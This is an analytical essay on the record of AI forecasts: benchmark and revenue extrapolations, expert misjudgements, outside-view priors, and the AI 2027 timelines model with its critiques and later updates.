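Todd thinks his forecasts would have been better if he had trusted the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued. He also underestimated gains at low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent, but he treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12.

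His explanation can be checked with simple extrapolations. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the usual method is to extend the logarithm of the odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score. This quantity rises in a straight line when the score follows a logistic curve. For the time horizon and revenue, the table extends ordinary exponential growth.

| | Plain extrapolation | People's forecast | Result |
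|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 93% | Slightly above the result (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 55% or 91% | 32% by December (Todd) | 94% |
| 80% time horizon, April 2026 | 1.0 or 1.7 hours | 3 hours by December (most forecasters) | 3.1 hours |
| Revenue, July 2026 | about $70 billion | $90 billion by December (superforecasters) | $100 billion |

On MATH, the extrapolation was much less accurate than Steinhardt's forecast. It assumed that Minerva's one-off jump from the year before would be repeated. In 2021 there was no trend to extend, because hardly any models had been tested on the benchmark.

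FrontierMath has two extrapolations because the best score rose from 2 to 24 percent within days at the end of 2024, when o3 was announced. A line from 2 percent through the end-of-2025 score of 40.7 percent reaches 91 percent by September 2026, while a line from 24 percent through the same end-of-2025 score reaches only 55 percent. Both lines beat Todd's forecast, but he made it before the end-of-2025 score was known, so the comparison favours the extrapolations.

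In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80 percent time horizon of about 28 minutes, if we estimate it as a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Doubling every 207 days, METR's long-run rate, would bring the horizon to about one hour by April 2026 and 2.5 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 131 days, the rate METR later estimated for the period since 2023, would bring it to 1.7 hours by April and almost 7 by the end of the year. Most forecasters predicted 3 hours, close to the slower projection, while Todd himself predicted 6, close to the faster one. Most forecasters had, in effect, extended the longer trend, as one would have done based on the earlier evidence on technology costs.

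Revenue also grew faster than extrapolation suggested. Many respondents to Epoch AI's survey assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have taken it from the actual starting point of $6.4 billion to at most $19 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the starting figure. Growth at that rate for another six and a half months gives the $70 billion in the table.

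The reasons people gave in the survey also favour extrapolation, at least modestly. On RE-Bench, those who relied more on past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, close to the result of 1.13. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some people set the trend aside because the tasks looked hard. A plain extrapolation would have beaten the superforecasters on most of the recent questions, but it would have come close to the actual results only if the forecaster had chosen the right stretch of data.

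### Revenue and jobs

Forecasts of AI's effects have a more mixed record than forecasts of its test scores. Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern about AI. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6 percent did.

Company leaders' forecasts about AI at work were too early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months, and the company's head of security expected AI employees with their own company accounts within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) counts both as failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had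 settled five prominent forecasts by August 2026 and found one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Amodei's forecast about code and one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts any that come true late as misses, so its score of one in five does not contradict Todd, who credited leaders with being roughly right about the pace.

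OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts much of this criticism. *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been about right on technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". In May 2026, The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reported that he had expected more entry-level office jobs to disappear by then. It also cited the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the economist David Autor suggested to *The Wall Street Journal* that their leaders may simply have realised that predicting economic ruin was bad for business. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this date.

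AI revenue can grow quickly while the labour market changes little. The world economy produces over $110 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI sales is less than a tenth of one percent of it. Sales can grow many times over before they show up in national statistics. Companies can also buy AI tools long before they work out which jobs to reorganise around them.

### Do experts underrate new technology?

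The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that experts can fail to see a technology coming even when it is very close. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and three years later he ran the first one. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that people would not fly for fifty years. Yudkowsky adds that most people had no idea nuclear weapons were coming until the bombing of Hiroshima.

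According to a published reply that checked these examples, they are weaker than they look. Szilard was reacting to Rutherford's speech, so the forecast helped bring about its own failure, and Rutherford may have played down the prospect on purpose. Asked what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said 10 percent, and events with a 10 percent chance do happen. Wright made his remark once, in private, during years of work on flight. More people knew of or expected nuclear weapons than Yudkowsky's account suggests, and wartime secrecy kept many others from finding out.

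Readers of the reply defended the examples, pointing out that a forecast which provokes someone into disproving it is still wrong, and that Fermi, the leading expert, did not yet have the information he needed to judge whether a reaction was possible. One reader argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if the set they come from is small. If flight and nuclear weapons are two of the hundred most important technologies, at least 2 percent of them surprised nearly everyone.

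That argument supports keeping some probability on an early surprise, but not the stronger claim that experts usually underrate technology. Simon and Minsky are equally good examples of experts who overrated it. Fye and colleagues checked forecasts more systematically and found that events came earlier than expected about as often as they came later.

### How much weight the recent record can bear

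The recent misses represent fewer independent errors than their number suggests, because a few model releases drive the scores on all these benchmarks at once. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with those on the other three tests in its survey. When reasoning models turned out better than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and the time horizon were all too low. The energy forecasts of the early 1970s also failed together for a single reason, but they were too high.

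People with a stake in the answer also chose many of the questions. The survey that Epoch AI analysed was designed to track something close to the *AI 2027* view of the future. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he was partly reviewing his own case. Benchmark designers usually build tests that current models fail but later ones might pass, so forecasters see few questions about abilities that barely improve. In Steinhardt's first round, AI fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberately misleading images, a quality few developers were trying to maximise.

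Expecting faster progress because recent forecasts were too slow may not make the next forecasts more accurate. Todd says that he made this correction by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. But the same kind of correction in 1970 would have made the United Nations' energy forecast for 2000 worse.

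## How much should inside-view arguments move an estimate of AI timelines?

Forecasts of human-level AI often come with a detailed argument for why it is near or far. The argument might be about how much AI speeds up research, or about which skills AI still lacks. Many sensible forecasts have failed, so readers who know that record have to decide how much such an argument should change their estimate.

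### Two ways to forecast

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described two ways to forecast in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper on how managers judge risks. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the case at hand, including the plan, the people and the likely obstacles. One who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

Kahneman learned the difference between the inside and outside views from his own project. In the 1970s he joined a team that was writing a textbook and curriculum on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked everyone to estimate when they would finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated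 Kahneman's team slightly below average, though his own estimate minutes earlier had been as short as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found the same optimism in public works. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. About nine in ten cost more than planned. On average, railways exceeded their estimates by 45 percent, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent, and roads by 20 percent. Flyvbjerg recommends adjusting each new estimate by the typical error of similar projects. The British government adopted this method as policy, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Reference Class Forecasting*.

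The correction is harder to make for AI timelines than for railway budgets. Many railways have been finished, and most went over budget, but no one has built a human-level AI, and technology forecasts have been wrong in both directions.

### Which cases resemble AI?

In a 2005 mailing-list debate, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant argued that people cannot make up a reference class and call the result an outside view. Kahneman's team had an obvious class, other curriculum teams, and "that's why the outside view worked". AI has several plausible ones:

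| Reference class | How it turned out | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of human-level AI before 1980 | Too early, often by decades | A later date |
| Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 | Mostly too low | An earlier date |
| Extrapolated technology costs | No significant bias up to 11 years ahead | Whatever the trend implies |
| Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead | 14% came true near the predicted time | Wide uncertainty in both directions |

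In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to build an outside view without relying on any one of these. He imagined someone who knows how long people have tried to build human-level AI and how much effort they have put in, but knows nothing about how close they are.

In the simplest version, each year since 1956, when AI research began, is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The estimate of that chance falls with every failure:

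E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the estimate before the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and a larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly. Davidson mostly sets v to 1 and N to 300. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of another 16 failures, up to 2036, is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent. This has the same form as Lindy's law, T/(T + t), but with a T of 363 years instead of 64. Starting from a chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to adding 299 imaginary years of failure to the real ones.

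The result depends heavily on N:

| Estimated chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for someone who knows nothing about the subject. It implies that researchers in 1956 should have given themselves a 91 percent chance of success within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

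Davidson chose N using four reference classes, so his estimate still depends on which classes he picked. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists them: ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to build, technologies under development in 2020 that might transform society, past technologies that did transform it, and famous mathematical conjectures. For the first class, Davidson found 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

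He also tried counting growth in research effort or compute as trials. Both were growing quickly, so this raised the estimate for 2036 to 8 percent using research effort and 15 percent using compute. His overall estimate is 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

The framework leaves out how capable AI has become. Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of the time was far from human level. Since then, the omission has made them too low. In the simplest version, another six years without human-level AI lower the chance of reaching it by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, even though AI improved enormously in those years.

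Some of the disagreement comes from the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) argues that people had stretched it to cover trend extrapolation, analogy, deference to experts, corrections for bias and even distrust of anything that sounds weird. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method used. This would help in debates about AI, where one person can extend the time-horizon trend to 2030, another can cite Herbert Simon's failed forecast, and both can claim to take the outside view. Flyvbjerg's data support comparing a project with similar ones, but they don't show that strange-sounding forecasts are usually wrong.

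### The AI 2027 timelines model

Daniel Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The scenario came with a model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, for forecasting when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

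The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. Its main inputs were:

- a starting horizon of 15 minutes;
- a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 months;
- the horizon a superhuman coder needs, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months and Lifland at 10 years;
- the shape of growth, with a weight of about 45 percent on growth faster than exponential;
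- how much AI speeds up its own development, rising from about 1.1 times the normal pace to about 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives.

In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 45, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The table leaves out the extra speed-up from AI research and counts 167 working hours in a month:

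| Horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the faster curve this delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. The assumed shape of growth affects that date much more.

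In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model, based partly on its code. One objection was that the faster curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. If AI could handle only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real starting point, the curve would still reach a horizon of 1.5 months in 45 months, compared with 29 months from the real starting point.

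titotal also found that the model did not fit the past. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had sped up progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The model's second version was supposed to start from a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Finally, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached only a few months.

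Lifland and his co-authors replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The poor fit to the past came largely from a coding error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program had AI research running at 3.06 times the normal pace instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this moved his median date by about nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic had prompted, plus a few smaller ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

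But they kept the faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. If developers can build one with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, are much the same whether a project takes one year or two, so later doublings should be easier. They answered the 15-nanosecond example by saying that an AI that weak should also start with a longer doubling time.

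The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when growth will speed up. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial at tasks that take weeks to months, and he admitted that the formula was too aggressive for shorter tasks. The 10 percent figure was also a guess. With the same starting doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months if each doubling takes 8 percent less time than the one before, which is the median that the group chose later. If each takes 15 percent less, the figure in the caption of a graph on the scenario's website, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months.

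Later data haven't settled the matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, and 14 months later Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours. The faster curve predicts that this much growth would take 14 months and the steady one 16, a difference well within METR's margin of error. Both were much closer than METR's original trend, which implied about two years. Lifland and Jurkovic were therefore right about the near future, but that isn't evidence for the part of their curve that goes to infinity.

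### The November 2026 update

The group has revised its forecasts several times, partly by changing the milestone:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland's median) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, corrected model | November 2029 (Lifland's median) |
| Early 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
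| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The early 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group had lost confidence in forecasts based on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon, if any, meant that AI could take over coding, and experts disagreed about whether the horizon was growing faster than exponentially. The group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

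METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

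They reached similar dates in several ways:

| Method | AI replaces the best AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
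| Run the main model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data about the same company over the same months. If Anthropic had one unusually good year, the forecasts from those methods are all too early.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the main model assigned less than a 4 percent probability to a speed-up this large by November. For the last method, Lifland and colleagues kept the few runs that matched the speed-up and used them to forecast. But when an outcome occurs that a model rated so unlikely, that is also a reason to doubt the model, including the runs that happened to match. The researchers looked for the cause of the error but could not reach a strong conclusion.

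Outsiders cannot check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, says that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

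Zvi moved less than some others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI can automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and suspects that some people are overreacting. He thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar pace. He notes that an Anthropic document had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

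### Arguments for a later date

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for a much later date in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He warned against extending a trend without understanding what drives it, citing the dot-com boom and bust. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development through software alone, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. He added that AI still lacked abilities that people take for granted, such as staying on track through a long project. In an interview around that time, he said he expected AI that could replace remote workers in about 2045.

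Erdil's argument is as much an inside view as Lifland's. Both depend on what limits AI research, and they mainly disagree about whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. METR's finding counts against Erdil if it holds up, because faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. His point about long projects is also somewhat weaker now that AI can finish tasks that take a person a week. In his favour, agents do much worse on real research than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes this partly to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

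The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss also gives a later date, a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That milestone is broader than replacing AI researchers, which explains part of the gap between 2047 and 2027. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and that milestone is close to the survey's. The survey's age probably explains more of the gap, because the researchers answered before reasoning models appeared. Some disagreement would remain even if forecasters used the same definition and evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

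### How far should one argument move an estimate?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and then reads an argument for it. If the claim is true, such an argument would look convincing 80 percent of the time. If it is false, the argument would still look convincing 30 percent of the time. The reader finds it convincing, so the new probability is

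(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, raises the estimate from 10% to about 23%, so the claim is still probably false. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Now suppose the reader finds a second argument that is just as convincing. If it relies on separate evidence, the odds rise by another factor of 2.7 and the probability reaches 44 percent. But if it is built on the same data, anyone who found the first argument convincing will probably find the second convincing too, whether or not the claim is true. Say the chances are now 95 percent if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06:

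| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before any argument | 10% |
| After one argument | 23% |
| After a second, from separate evidence | 44% |
| After a second, from the same data | 24% |

Past failures are useful here mainly as evidence about the 30 percent chance that a false claim comes with a convincing argument. Tybout had good reasons to expect energy use to outgrow the historical relation, and Cotra had good reasons to expect slow algorithmic progress, but in both cases those reasons made the forecast worse. The estimate rises from 10 percent to only 13 percent if false claims come with a convincing argument 60 percent of the time, but to 64 percent if they do so just 5 percent of the time.

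Readers also tend to see the best arguments, because those are the ones that spread. Suppose ten people independently argue for a false claim, and each has a 30 percent chance of producing a convincing argument. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. If the claim is true, that chance is almost 100 percent. Someone who starts at 10 percent and sees only the best of the ten arguments should therefore hardly change their estimate.

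The same calculation applies to METR's report. Such a large speed-up had a 4 percent chance in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. If METR would report a real speed-up 80 percent of the time, and would report one 10 percent of the time when there was none, because of noisy scores or an unusually slow earlier period, then its report raises the chance that the speed-up is real to 25 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the chance rises to 77 percent. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody knows how often such an investigation goes wrong. Someone who had taken Anthropic's earlier statements seriously would also have started well above 4 percent.

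### What earns an argument more weight

An inside-view argument deserves more weight if it has some of these features:

- **It states a cause that others can measure.** Carey could show in 2018 that training compute would soon become unaffordable because anyone could check the price of chips.
- **It has made forecasts that could easily have failed and did not.** The *AI 2027* model passed a test of this kind when the time horizon grew faster than METR's original trend.
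- **Its evidence comes from separate sources.** A similar speed-up at OpenAI or Google, measured by someone else, would add more than another calculation from Anthropic's scores.
- **Its conclusion survives changes to the inputs.** If the answer moves by years when one guess changes from 10 to 8 percent, the argument is only as good as that guess.

An inside-view argument should get less weight if it depends on a threshold nobody has measured, if the main data are secret, or if its supporters explain away each failed forecast by adjusting the model. A vivid story should get no extra weight for its detail. If a scenario needs ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 35 percent chance. The outcome may still be more likely than that, because other sequences can lead to it.

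By these standards, the November update deserves some weight, but less than its authors' confidence suggests. It names a cause, AI speeding up research, and its forecast for 2027 can clearly be proved wrong. But most of its evidence comes from one company, outsiders have not seen the most important part, and the group's own model did not predict the result. Such dates can also be fragile. Fixing errors and weak points in the *AI 2027* model, most of them found by two critics, moved its median by more than two years.

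### Should people ignore these arguments?

The best reason to give inside-view arguments almost no weight is that nobody has a record of correctly predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Without such forecasts, readers cannot measure how much more often true arguments convince people than false ones do. If the two rates are close, even a brilliant argument should change an estimate very little. The forecasts are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey of AI researchers, the median forecast moved by 13 years for machines that outperform people at every task and by 48 years for the full automation of labour. Changes that large in a single year suggest that the answers depended mostly on mood and recent news.

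A forecaster with enough free choices can also justify almost any date. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and his co-authors liked this part of the critique, but replied that the alternative to a flawed model is a guess with no model. That is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make their results accurate.

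On the other side, people who relied on general scepticism have done badly in recent years. Superforecasters, whose strength is partly their use of base rates, underestimated AI's test scores more than AI experts did. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI's future that relied heavily on the inside view. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that four years later it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. This is one success, and people remember it because it was right, but a reader who ignored it in 2021 would have been less prepared.

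His later scenario, *AI 2027*, has a more mixed record. Second Thoughts reported that, at an earlier check, AI's speed-up of research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted for that point. AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent of its predicted level and later passed the prediction. A later METR estimate put the research speed-up ahead of schedule. *AI 2027* could be right about the general direction without correctly predicting which part would come early.

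Someone who refuses to use any of these arguments is still making a forecast. Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. A person who enrols without considering AI has in effect assumed that it will not soon transform legal work.

Forecasts of test scores one to three years ahead have clearly been less accurate when they ignored detailed arguments, so those arguments deserve substantial weight in such forecasts. Nobody has comparable evidence for the date of human-level AI, so it is hard to justify a likelihood ratio much above two or three for any one argument. A ratio of two to three would raise a 10 percent estimate to between 18 and 25 percent. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be one of the first of its kind that anyone can check.
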